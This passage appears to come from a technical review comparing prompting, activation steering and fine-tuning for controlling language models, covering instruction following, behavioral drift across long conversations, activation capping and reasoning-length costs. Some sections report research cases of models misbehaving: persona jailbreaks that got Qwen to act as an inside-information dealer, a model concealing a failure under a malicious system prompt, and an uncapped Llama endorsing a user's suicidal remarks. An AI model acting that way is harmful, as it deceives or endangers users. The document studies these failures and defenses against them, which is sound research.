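All of the graded texts were short. AxBench and SteerScope stopped their AlpacaEval answers at 128 tokens, Macocco and colleagues stopped theirs at 100, and the summaries were limited to 50 to 300. None of these tests could detect a steered model that starts repeating itself after 500 tokens, or a prompted model that stops following its instruction at that point. Macocco and colleagues also checked texts of 300 tokens and found negligible relative changes in their measures. This suggests that their results hold for slightly longer answers, but not that they hold for an essay or a long conversation.

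SteerScope also tested only one trained LoRA per concept, which gave fine-tuning fewer chances than steering. That LoRA may not be typical, since the one Castillo and colleagues compared with conditional pretraining lost little text quality, though on a different model and different concepts.

Prompts were also tested at only one or two settings, but this limitation casts less doubt on their advantage. A wider search could only add operating points, and the generated prompt was already undominated. The search would help most at high levels of behavior change, where SteerScope has only the fixed prompt to compare with A-PSR.

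Model size is the largest uncertainty. The biggest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Most evidence suggests that prompting gains more from size than steering does. On AxBench, prompting's score rose much more than ReFT-r1's between the 2B and 9B models. Braun and colleagues found that prompting caught up with steering as models grew, and Macocco and colleagues found that prompting worked better and steering worse in larger Qwen models.

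But larger models may also tolerate steering better. In the summarization study, they stayed coherent at steering strengths that ruined smaller models' output. A-PSR reduced relevance by 0.484 on Gemma-2-2B but by only 0.198 on Gemma-2-9B, and its concept gain was higher on the larger model (1.410 versus 1.312). A-PSR is trained to imitate a prompted model, so better prompting may also improve steering.

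## Damage to instruction following

Suppose a user asks for three bullet points on tides in under 40 words. A model can fail this request in three ways, and a test for one can easily miss the others.

- **Leaving the topic.** The model writes three short bullets about seaside holidays. A program that counts bullets and words would pass this answer.
- **Breaking a checkable demand.** The model writes a good 60-word paragraph about the moon's gravity. A judge that grades only relevance would give it full marks.
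- **Obeying the wrong one of two conflicting instructions.** The system prompt says never to use lists, so the model has to disobey either the company or the user. If the company's app can't display lists, writing bullets is the failure. If the rule is only a default style, the failure is refusing to write them.

Judge models are a poor substitute for programs when a program can check whether an instruction was followed. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews tests in which Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once. The success rate was 0.657 when measured by a judge model and 0.213 when measured by a program.

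### How a constant vector overrides a request

The instruction to write three bullets matters most at a few tokens. After each bullet, the model either stops or starts another one. Near the end of the network, where a steering vector's effect on the token scores is roughly constant, we can write the choice as

$$\log\frac{p(\text{stop})}{p(\text{continue})} = m_t + \alpha s$$

where m_t is what the prompt and the text so far contribute at token t, and αs is what steering contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m_t is −4 after the first and second bullets and +3 after the third. These are the chances of stopping:

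| | No steering | Steered toward detail (αs = −4) | Steered toward brevity (αs = +4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After bullet 1 | 2% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| After bullet 2 | 2% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| After bullet 3 | 95% | 27% | over 99% |
| Exactly three bullets | 92% | 27% | 25% |

When a prompt asks for three bullets within 40 words, steering toward brevity helps the model meet the word limit, but half of the answers stop after one bullet. The prompt makes the model less likely to stop before the third bullet ends and more likely to stop afterward, while the steering vector pushes it toward stopping by the same amount throughout.

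Steering can also weaken m_t itself. In an attention step, the score for an earlier token depends on the dot product of the current token's query vector and the earlier token's key vector, k. Adding v to the query changes this score in proportion to v · k, so "under 40 words" gets less attention if v raises the scores of other tokens more. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that steering queries substantially reduced attention to important tokens. When steered toward power-seeking, Llama 3.1 8B often ignored quantities in word problems, and in one case claimed that the prompt didn't give the cost of a pizza when it did. The paper's remedy, SKOP, projects the vector so that it disturbs attention less. This slightly lowered the maximum steering effect but kept performance on other tasks much steadier.

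Going off topic is the best-documented of the three failures for vectors added to the residual stream, and it appears as lost relevance in SteerScope.

### Steering toward an instruction

A steering vector can also push a model toward following an instruction. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed difference-of-means vectors from requests with and without an instruction such as "answer in lowercase". For format instructions, they shifted each token's activation along the vector to its average position for requests with the instruction, so a token already at that position is not shifted.

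One study tested Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models on the format rules in IFEval. When the prompt left out the rule, the models followed it about 10% of the time by chance and about 30% of the time with steering. When the prompt included the rule, they followed it 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and steering notably improved compliance in two of the four models.

GPT-4o measured quality by writing up to five yes-or-no questions about each request and answering them for each response. Steering alone lowered the share of positive answers about as much as adding the written rule did. The written rule was the better choice because it produced far more compliance. Adding steering to the written rule lowered quality slightly further in three of the four models.

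These averages also come from settings that Stolfo and colleagues had screened. They rejected any layer at which steering produced text with suspiciously low perplexity, a sign of repetition, and left the model unsteered if no layer improved compliance. Some outputs were still bad. One story steered toward capital letters alternated between two nearly identical sentences, and its quality score fell from 1 to 0.4. An answer about the 13 colonies listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among them.

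An averaged vector also loses the details of an instruction. One IFEval rule requires the response to end with an exact sentence, which differs from prompt to prompt, and the average can't contain them all. In the tides request, a vector could encode "use bullets" and "be brief" but not easily "three" and "40". When Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 toward brevity on a request for a movie plot, the answer shrank from 324 words to 81 at a strength of 20, and to a single 23-word sentence at a strength of 40. The engineer would have to find the strength that gives the right length, and that strength might not suit the next request.

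Steering vectors built from instructions not to use a word made that word more likely. Subtracting a vector for including the word had the intended effect.

### Steering that emphasizes the instruction too much

Other methods leave the instruction in the prompt and make the model attend to it more. PASTA makes selected parts of the network attend less to everything except the instruction, and SpotLight raises the instruction's share of attention to a target level. Too much attention to a formatting rule, for example, makes the model neglect the question.

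Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, tried to prevent this with a method called DIRECTER. It multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, which changes how much attention they get, and then checks the result at every step:

1. The model computes its next-token probabilities without steering.
2. It computes them again with steering at every layer.
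3. If the steered model's favorite token has at least half the original probability of the original favorite, DIRECTER accepts the steered prediction.
4. Otherwise it halves the number of steered layers and tries again, and if every attempt fails, it uses the unsteered prediction.

Suppose the unsteered model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 and a bullet symbol 0.3. If steering makes the bullet the most likely token, DIRECTER accepts it, because 0.3 is more than half of 0.5. It would reject the bullet if the unsteered probability were 0.2. The method can therefore change the choice between tokens with similar unsteered probabilities, but it can't force a token that is unlikely under the unsteered model.

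The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction was in the prompt in every row. The last two columns come from a version of GSM8K with a required output format:

| Method | IFEval prompts with every demand met | Format followed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Prompt with examples | 74.8% | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA, default | 66.7% | 99.2% | 48.1% |
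| PASTA, tuned | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, default | 59.7% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 78.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% |

At its default setting, SpotLight got the format right almost every time but solved fewer than half as many problems as the unsteered model. It also followed fewer of the IFEval instructions, so steering meant to improve instruction following made it worse. Tuning fixed that, but both methods still solved fewer problems than the unsteered model.

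DIRECTER avoided these losses. GPT-4o-mini graded its text 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.39 without steering and 4.24 for tuned PASTA. The grader also judged that 91.7% of DIRECTER's answers achieved the main goal of the request, compared with 84.8% without steering.

DIRECTER's advantage is smaller when compared with a better prompt. Adding examples to the prompt worked as well as DIRECTER on the formatted math problems, though DIRECTER scored 4 points higher on IFEval. Its IFEval gains were also smaller in other models, at 0.3 points in Llama 3.2 1B and about 2 points in Qwen2.5 14B.

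Part of the gain may be unrelated to emphasizing the instruction. When Kang and Kim scaled randomly chosen prompt tokens instead, Llama's average IFEval accuracy still rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% for the real method. The random-token result has an uncertainty of about 1.1 points, so this effect could be small.

### When a prompt contains too many instructions

A system prompt that controls behavior adds rules to every user request. A model that is fairly reliable on each rule may still rarely follow all of them. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed a lone rule about bullet points 88% of the time and a lone rule about character count 81% of the time. If failures are independent, it would follow both rules 71% of the time (0.88 × 0.81), and a model that follows each of ten rules 90% of the time would follow all ten 35% of the time.

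Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested this with 15 models and 36 kinds of rule, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. Programs checked every answer. With k rules in the prompt, the average success rate on each rule was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Adding rules makes a model worse at following each one and gives it more chances to fail. With eight rules, models followed each rule about 41% of the time on average, and all eight 5.7% of the time. If each rule were followed independently at that average rate, models would follow all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The actual figure is higher, probably because models differ greatly and the strongest ones account for most of the complete successes.

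GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but its rate of complete success still fell below 50% when it was given seven rules. Twelve of the models fell below 50% with three rules or fewer. Compliance with rules about structure fell about twice as fast as compliance with rules about words. Having the model plan its answer first didn't help, and letting it correct itself or take the best of five attempts let it handle only one or two more rules.

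Results with keywords look far better. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 given words. The best model included 68% of them at 500. Accuracy fell in three patterns:

- o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to about 150 words or more, then declined.
- GPT-4.1 declined steadily.
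- Llama 4 Scout and other weaker models dropped quickly, then leveled off at 7% to 15%.

At high instruction counts, most errors were required words left out entirely. With around 150 to 200 instructions, models were more likely to follow those near the start of the list, so putting important rules first may help at that length. Most reports stayed coherent, which suggests that overload mainly makes models miss checkable requirements rather than drift off topic. The exceptions were o3 and o4-mini, which wrote short reports. At 500 keywords, o3 wrote about 1,500 tokens, which left little room for ordinary sentences.

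The original test is now too easy for newer models. In Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, several 2026 models included all 500 words, and GPT-5.5 included about 99% of them at most counts up to 5,000. The experiment was informal, and Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, but when it reran the test on three older models, the results closely matched the published curves.

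GPT-5.5 can handle 5,000 keywords but not seven assorted rules, partly because the two tests are scored differently. An answer with 99% of 5,000 keywords is missing 50 of them, so it would fail a test that requires every rule to hold. Keywords are also easier because each has to appear only once, whereas a limit on sentence length applies to the whole answer. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on the type of instruction and the scoring. Kutomanov measured a capacity of 37 to 38 rules in GPT-4o mini, but each rule only replaced one word with another, and the capacity was the number of rules at which 95% of replacements were right.

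Real system prompts resemble the harder tests. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025) come from applications in which models act as agents, and average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints. Kutomanov reports that the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested lists of 10 to 160 rules, varying their format and their place in the system prompt or user message. Kutomanov reports that at 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, regardless of the list's format or place.

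### Training for long reasoning

Training on narrow behaviors such as a persona or a tone could damage instruction following in the same way that it damages other abilities, but before-and-after IFEval scores for such training are hard to find. The clearest pairs come from training models to reason at length. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) compared three instruction-tuned models with reasoning models that other developers had built from them:

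| Original model | Reasoning model | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4% → 78.7% | 61.8 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | s1-32B | 81.0% → 58.0% | 60.1 → 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0% → 57.1% | 59.1 → 46.7 |

(FollowBench gives a model several constraints at once and has a judge model grade the result.)

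The drop in the table looks like forgetting, since solutions to math and programming problems contain few demands like "under 40 words", but part of it may come from the reasoning itself. Reasoning can hurt instruction following without any change to the weights. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) prompted 14 models to reason step by step before answering, and 13 of them did worse on IFEval. A model that reasons about the causes of tides for several paragraphs may be less likely to apply a word limit when it answers. Running the trained models with their reasoning switched off would help separate this effect from lost ability.

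The newest models in these tests show no obvious weakness. Reasoning models generally did better than others on the keyword test, although DeepSeek-R1 included only 30.9% of the words when asked to include 500. These comparisons are between different models, so they can't rule out that reasoning training weakens instruction following somewhat and other training then restores it. Fine-tuning can also improve instruction following. Kutomanov describes how reinforcement learning that rewarded meeting every listed requirement raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points.

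Fine-tuning has therefore caused models to break checkable demands, and in SteerScope LoRA and full fine-tuning also made answers less relevant.

### Conflicts between instructions

None of these studies directly measures how often a model obeys the wrong instruction when a behavioral system prompt contradicts the user. The closest evidence comes from Ji and colleagues, who found that models given personas broke 17 to 30 points more of the checkable constraints. But a persona such as a cardiologist doesn't contradict a constraint such as a ban on commas. Vasileva wrote 444 prompts with contradictory rules, such as avoiding the letter "e" but including the word "telephone", to find out which rule models drop, but both rules are in the same request, so neither has more authority than the other.

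Stolfo and colleagues expect problems when steering toward conflicting instructions, but they tested only compatible ones. An ungated steering vector that suppresses lists is applied at the same strength whether or not the user has asked for bullets. That suits a company whose app can't display lists, but not one that wants a default style users can override. A system prompt can allow the override by adding "unless the user asks for one". Fine-tuning could also teach the exception if the training set includes users who ask for lists and get them.

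If a company's prompt forbids lists and a user asks for bullet points about tides, the model may write a paragraph instead. To find out whether the rule caused this, an engineer has to run the request with and without the rule. If the model writes a paragraph both times, it is bad at the format. If it writes bullets only when the rule is removed, the rule has overridden the user's request, and whether that counts as damage depends on what the company wanted.

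## How control and text quality change over long outputs and conversations

Over a long conversation, a behavior can fade, or it can persist while the text deteriorates. Suppose a company tells its assistant to answer in at most three sentences. Twenty messages into a conversation, the assistant may be writing five paragraphs again, or it may still be writing three sentences but nearly the same three every time. Prompts mostly risk fading, while steering at a constant strength mostly risks deterioration. A test that stops after one short answer can easily miss both problems.

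### The loss that occurs without any control

Models also get worse over a conversation even when nobody is trying to change their behavior. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of writing and problem-solving tasks. The user either stated the whole task in one message or gave an incomplete request and filled it in over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the task was spread over several turns. The models lost some ability, but mostly they became less reliable, and once they made a mistake they didn't recover.

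This loss has to be subtracted before we can blame a control method for what happens in a long conversation. If U is the uncontrolled model's accuracy and C is the controlled model's, at turn 1 and at a later turn T, the cost that the method adds over the conversation is

$$(U_T - C_T) - (U_1 - C_1)$$

Suppose that an uncontrolled model's score falls from 80% to 50% over a long conversation, while a steered model's score falls from 76% to 42%. The steered model's score fell by 34 points, but 30 of those points match the drop without steering. Steering lowered the score by 4 points at the start and 8 at the end, so its effect grew by 4 points over the conversation.

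The size of the baseline loss depends on the conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the loss comes from models misinterpreting what users mean, not from lost capability. Their method for reducing these misinterpretations significantly reduced the loss. If they are right, users who state each request fully should see a much smaller drop than 39%, so an engineer needs to run the uncontrolled model on the same conversations instead of relying on the published figure.

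### Why prompted behavior fades

A system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a 50-token prompt would get 11% of it in a context of 450 tokens and 1.5% in a context of 3,250. The rest would go to the user's messages and the model's replies, which may contain nothing that supports the prompt's instruction.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well LLaMA2-chat-70B kept following its system prompt during a conversation. They had two copies of the model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. For example, one might have to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. To test the French speaker at a given round, they replaced the other copy's message with a question about what to do in London and had a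 program estimate the probability that the answer was in French. Their benchmark has 100 system prompts, each with a test question and a scoring program.

Over 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began following its partner's. It had never seen the partner's prompt, so it was presumably imitating the partner's messages. So a competing example in a conversation can weaken a prompt's effect, as can the conversation's length.

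Li and colleagues also tracked the share of attention that one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the share would decline smoothly regardless of turns. They propose that the model's own text stays within the narrow range of directions that the prompt's activations occupy, while a user's messages add new directions, and they prove this for a simplified transformer. If this holds more generally, a prompt should last better through one long answer than through a conversation with the same number of tokens. However, results from one head in one model are only weak evidence for this.

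To test whether more attention would help, they designed split-softmax. If the system prompt's share of attention is π, the method raises it to

$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

and shrinks the other tokens' shares to fit. At k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. They compared it with repeating the system prompt before user messages, and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods lowered MMLU accuracy more as they made the instruction more stable. At a similar MMLU loss, split-softmax was better early in the conversation and repetition was better later. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but not over a longer exchange, which is a good reason not to choose a method from single-turn results.

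LLaMA2 is an old model, but the problem persists. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that several model architectures followed instructions less well as conversations got longer. It also cites Yan and colleagues, who found that models eventually return to their default way of responding.

### Why constant steering wears out the text

The software adds a steering vector again at every token, so the vector doesn't get diluted in this way. The trouble is that the steered words also stay in the context and influence later tokens, so the vector and the earlier text both push the model toward the target.

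Here is a rough model of this feedback. Let $x_t$ be how far the text leans toward the target at token t, let β be the fraction of that lean that carries over to the next token, and let p be the push from steering:

$$x_t = \beta x_{t-1} + p$$

If each step adds a constant push p and carries over a fraction β of the text's previous lean, the lean approaches p/(1 − β). With p = 1 and β = 0.9, it starts at 1 and climbs toward 10, so a strength that looks right in the first sentence can be far too strong a page later. If β reaches 1, the lean grows without limit, which is roughly what happens when a text gets stuck repeating itself.

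Herbster and colleagues tested this in conversation, and write that no earlier work had evaluated steering over several turns. They steered a model that had a malicious system prompt, and an unsteered copy of the same model played the user. The honesty test had 20 scenarios of 5 turns, and in each turn the user asked about a different part of a concealed failure. The compassion test had 40 conversations of 10 turns with a user in distress. The researchers measured repetition by counting sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and four-word sequences that had already appeared. They also report these counts for unsteered models, because both tend to rise as a conversation grows.

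Adding the same vector to every token led to a lot of repetition, both within and between replies. Two gated methods, StTP and StMP, produced substantially less repetition and kept the trait. This fits the feedback account, since a gate closes when the text is already on target. But the gates also leave neutral tokens alone, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from breaking the feedback.

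Timing can matter even within one sentence. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the verb tense of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. When the models could choose what sentence to write, steering at every step produced the intended tense without broken text 94% of the time for Llama and 96% for Qwen, but it often changed the topic. For example, one prompt for a random sentence normally led to a description of a sunset over the ocean, but with steering toward the present tense, the model wrote as a 25-year-old vegetarian introducing herself.

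They then varied when they steered. In one example, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing." Steering toward the past at every generated token gave "It was a day", while steering only the token before the verb gave "It was snowing." Steering that began at the verb itself had no effect. They found that late or extended steering can cause topic shifts and broken text. This part of the study covered two tenses and three examples per task, so it shows that timing can matter but not how often it does.

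### Changing the strength during an answer

In the feedback model, holding the lean at 1 takes a push of 1 at the first token and 1 − β at each later token, or 0.1 when β is 0.9. If damage grows with the square of the push, a constant push of 1 over 100 tokens does 100 units of damage, and the tapered push does about 2. Real text won't follow the formula closely, but it explains why pushing hard at the start and weakly afterward might work.

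Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compared several schedules on Mistral 7B Instruct. They steered its language, safety and formality by adding vectors to the outputs of its attention heads. These are results for one question about types of desert, steered toward Italian:

| Schedule | Strength | What the model wrote | Rise in perplexity |
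|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 1 | Fluent English | 26.75 |
| Constant | 1 | Correct Italian | 2.57 |
| Constant | 4 | Italian words in a meaningless order | 5.09 |
| Falling steadily to zero | 1 | Correct Italian | 2.33 |

Steering toward Italian on only the first token produced "Due", the Italian for "two", which the model then continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". A language switch needs a few unambiguous words before the model will continue in the new language. But *One Token Can Be Enough* found that steering just the start of a response often worked well, so the right duration evidently depends on the behavior.

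The perplexity column is a misleading measure of fluency. The scores reflect how surprising a text is after a prompt full of Italian examples, so they penalize the wrong language as well as bad writing. The fluent English therefore gets a much worse score than the Italian nonsense.

Their own method, Dynamic Activation Composition, sets the strength at each token from how much steering would change the next word:

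$$\alpha_t = \min\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_t^{\text{steered}}),\; 2\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the unsteered next-token distribution and $p_t^{\text{steered}}$ is the distribution at a strength of 2, both limited to the most likely tokens. Once the answer is clearly in Italian, the two distributions nearly agree and the strength falls toward 0. Adjusting the strength this way gave the best trade-off between control and perplexity in most tests that combined a language with unsafe or informal answers. The strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens, as the feedback model predicts, so even the steadily falling schedule probably steered too hard in the middle of an answer.

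These were single answers from one 7-billion-parameter model. In a conversation, a user who writes in English would make the two distributions diverge again, and the method should then steer more strongly, but the study didn't test that.

### Models that recover from steering

Steered behavior can also fade within an answer while the vector is still applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, and steered each answer with an unrelated SAE feature. They tuned the strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again, and its score rose from 0 to 75. The second attempt still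 contained an irrelevant reference to the physics of light.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of its steered answers and improved about half of those, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The recovery rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the tuned strength, because stronger steering made the text repetitive. The study counted only explicit restarts, so returns to the topic without one may be more common.

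The off-topic text already in the answer seems to trigger the restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of a steered answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. With steering still on, the model restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about 50% of those restarts succeeded.

They also tested what keeps the model on topic after a restart. They steered every continuation in the same way but changed the text that came before it:

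| Text before the continuation | Relevance of the continuation |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text helped substantially, which is direct evidence that earlier words can weaken a steering vector's effect as well as strengthen it. The model's own correction helped about twice as much, but McKenzie and colleagues couldn't establish why.

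Recovery is a loss of control for a developer who wants the steering to work, and the user also sees the failed first attempt. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track after going off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such an instruction and a steering vector might therefore counteract each other when used together. However, all the vectors in this study were irrelevant to the question, and it is not yet known whether models resist steering toward honesty or brevity.

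### Trained behavior can drift too

Fine-tuned behavior can drift over time, even though it doesn't rely on a prompt that can be diluted or a steering vector whose effect can accumulate. The best-studied example of this drift is in the helpful assistant character that developers train into chat models.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how close Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B stay to their normal character during conversations. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost, and subtracted the average activation in those roles from the average when the model was acting as itself. A model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, indicates how close it is to its normal character. Other AI models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects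 and no system prompt.

The models stayed within their normal range when they helped with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply. So this drift depends more on what the user has just asked than on how long the conversation has run. After a jailbreak got Qwen to act as a dealer in inside information, several ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request half of the time.

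*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long programming sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. Replacing the earlier session with a summary (compaction) didn't reliably undo the drift, so context length alone probably wasn't the cause.

An exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted just before the test, restored the assistant's usual tone in every model. But it improved adherence to format rules no more than a similarly structured exchange that didn't mention the persona. That improvement may therefore come from interrupting the session rather than from reminding the model of its persona.

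### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' remedy is activation capping, which steers a token only when its position on the Assistant Axis falls below a floor τ:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here h is the activation and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the floor is 2, a token at 4 doesn't change, a token at 1.9 moves by 0.1, and a token at −3 moves by 5. The method's effect can't build up the way a constant push can, because it never moves a token past the floor. It also moves borderline tokens only slightly, while StTP moves them all the way to a distant target.

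The gentleness of capping matters because the floor is high, at the 25th percentile of positions across all the role-playing and normal answers. This is about where the average normal answer lies, so capping probably adjusts many ordinary tokens, but only slightly.

Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. This reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on IFEval, MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved some scores. The jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would leave roughly 26% to 35% of them working.

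The claim of no loss is a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and the floor using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they used for evaluation. They also ranked settings by the sum of the four benchmark changes, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

The evidence that capping prevents drift during a conversation comes from a few case studies. In one, an uncapped Llama gradually presented itself as a distressed user's special companion and eventually endorsed suicidal remarks. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the model suggested contact with other people and recognized the remarks as signs of distress. Replaying the messages keeps the comparison fair, but the simulated user couldn't react to the capped model's better replies. The benchmarks consist of separate questions, so they don't measure whether capped text becomes repetitive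 after many turns.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that capping floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal answers in another language fall below the English floor, capping will keep adjusting the model's activations even when the text hasn't drifted.

### Training for consistency over many turns

Another remedy is to train on whole conversations. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* for models that play a patient, a student or a chat partner. Prompted models often slipped out of these roles, even with a reminder at every turn. For example, a model playing a patient with depression might sound cheerful after one reply.

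They used PPO and had a judge model compare each line $r_t$ with the persona P, scoring it 1 if the two were consistent and 0 if not. The average over a conversation of T lines is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Training with scores of this kind as the reward reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Because the persona stayed in the prompt, this is evidence that training helps a model follow a prompt for longer, but it doesn't show that training can replace the prompt.

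A persona-consistency score is of little use for detecting losses in fluency or capability. A simulated patient who made the same complaint in every reply would be perfectly consistent with the persona, so training on consistency could reward the same repetition that constant steering causes. Measuring the variety of the replies would detect this repetition, and a general benchmark would show whether the model had lost abilities it had before training.

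### The missing three-way comparison

No study appears to have tracked prompting, steering and fine-tuning through the same long conversations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares all three on 50 behaviors, but it used GPT-4 as the prompting baseline and mainly Llama 3.1 8B for steering and fine-tuning, so the differences it found between methods could be due to the models.

A fair test would apply steering, prompting and fine-tuning to the same model, match them on behavior at the first turn, and then track behavior and text quality over later turns. A copy without any of these methods would show how much loss happens anyway. The test would also need live or simulated users, not just replayed messages, because in a replay the model gets the same next question whether or not it has started repeating itself, whereas a real user might complain, rephrase the request or leave.

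## Accuracy costs of controlling the length and style of reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before it gives a one-line answer, and the user waits for and pays for all of them. Developers can shorten the working by prompting, steering or training. How much accuracy the model loses depends on whether the removed text was helping it.

### What shorter reasoning removes

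Written reasoning lets a model work one step at a time and refer back to each result, but some of the text doesn't help with this. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, for the larger of two consecutive even numbers whose product is 288 in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*. The model found 16 and 18, then confirmed them by multiplying, factoring and listing other products, using 1,761 tokens in total. When steered toward concise reasoning, it got the same answer in 788 tokens.

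As an invented example, suppose a problem takes 300 tokens to solve. The model's first solution is right 90% of the time, and a full check, which takes another 300 tokens, catches half of its errors:

| Budget | What fits | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | The solution and a full check | 95% |
| 300 tokens | The solution | 90% |
| 150 tokens | Half of the solution, then a guess | 10% |

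Halving the length of the reasoning lowers accuracy by 5 points, and halving it again lowers accuracy by another 80. Even the first halving can remove a check that looks like repetition but would have caught a mistake.

An average score can hide the second loss. Suppose a test has five problems like this one and 95 easy ones that each take 75 tokens to solve and 75 to check. Cutting the budget from 300 tokens to 150 lowers the average score from about 95% to 91%, but accuracy on the five long problems falls from 90% to 10%.

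### Prompts for shorter reasoning

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested 31 prompts on mathematics problems, with instructions such as "be concise" or a limit on the number of words. They propose that each question i has a token complexity $\tau_i$ for a given model, and that the model's answer is right only if its response has at least that many tokens:

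$$\text{correct}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_i \ge \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens. Of the 31 prompts, 29 fitted the rule, regardless of reasoning style.

These are some of their results on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro:

| Instruction | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | Llama 3.3 70B accuracy | Llama 3.3 70B tokens |
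|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 81% | 586 | 74% | 552 |
| Be concise | 80% | 415 | 77% | 443 |
| Don't use proper grammar | 79% | 189 | 68% | 217 |
| Use only bullet points | 75% | 185 | 70% | 194 |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79% | 222 | 63% | 304 |
| Give only the final answer | 42% | 10 | 43% | 20 |

Without proper grammar, GPT-4o wrote 68% fewer tokens and lost only 2 points of accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that length affects accuracy far more than style does. That fits GPT-4o better than Llama. Llama wrote more with numbers and equations than with bullet points, but its accuracy was 7 points lower with numbers and equations.

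Across models and benchmarks, a threshold for each question correctly separated right answers from wrong ones about 90% to 97% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested each threshold on the same 31 results they used to fit it. Also, a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits perfectly without showing that a threshold exists. The highest figures come from GSM8K, where models probably get many questions right every time.

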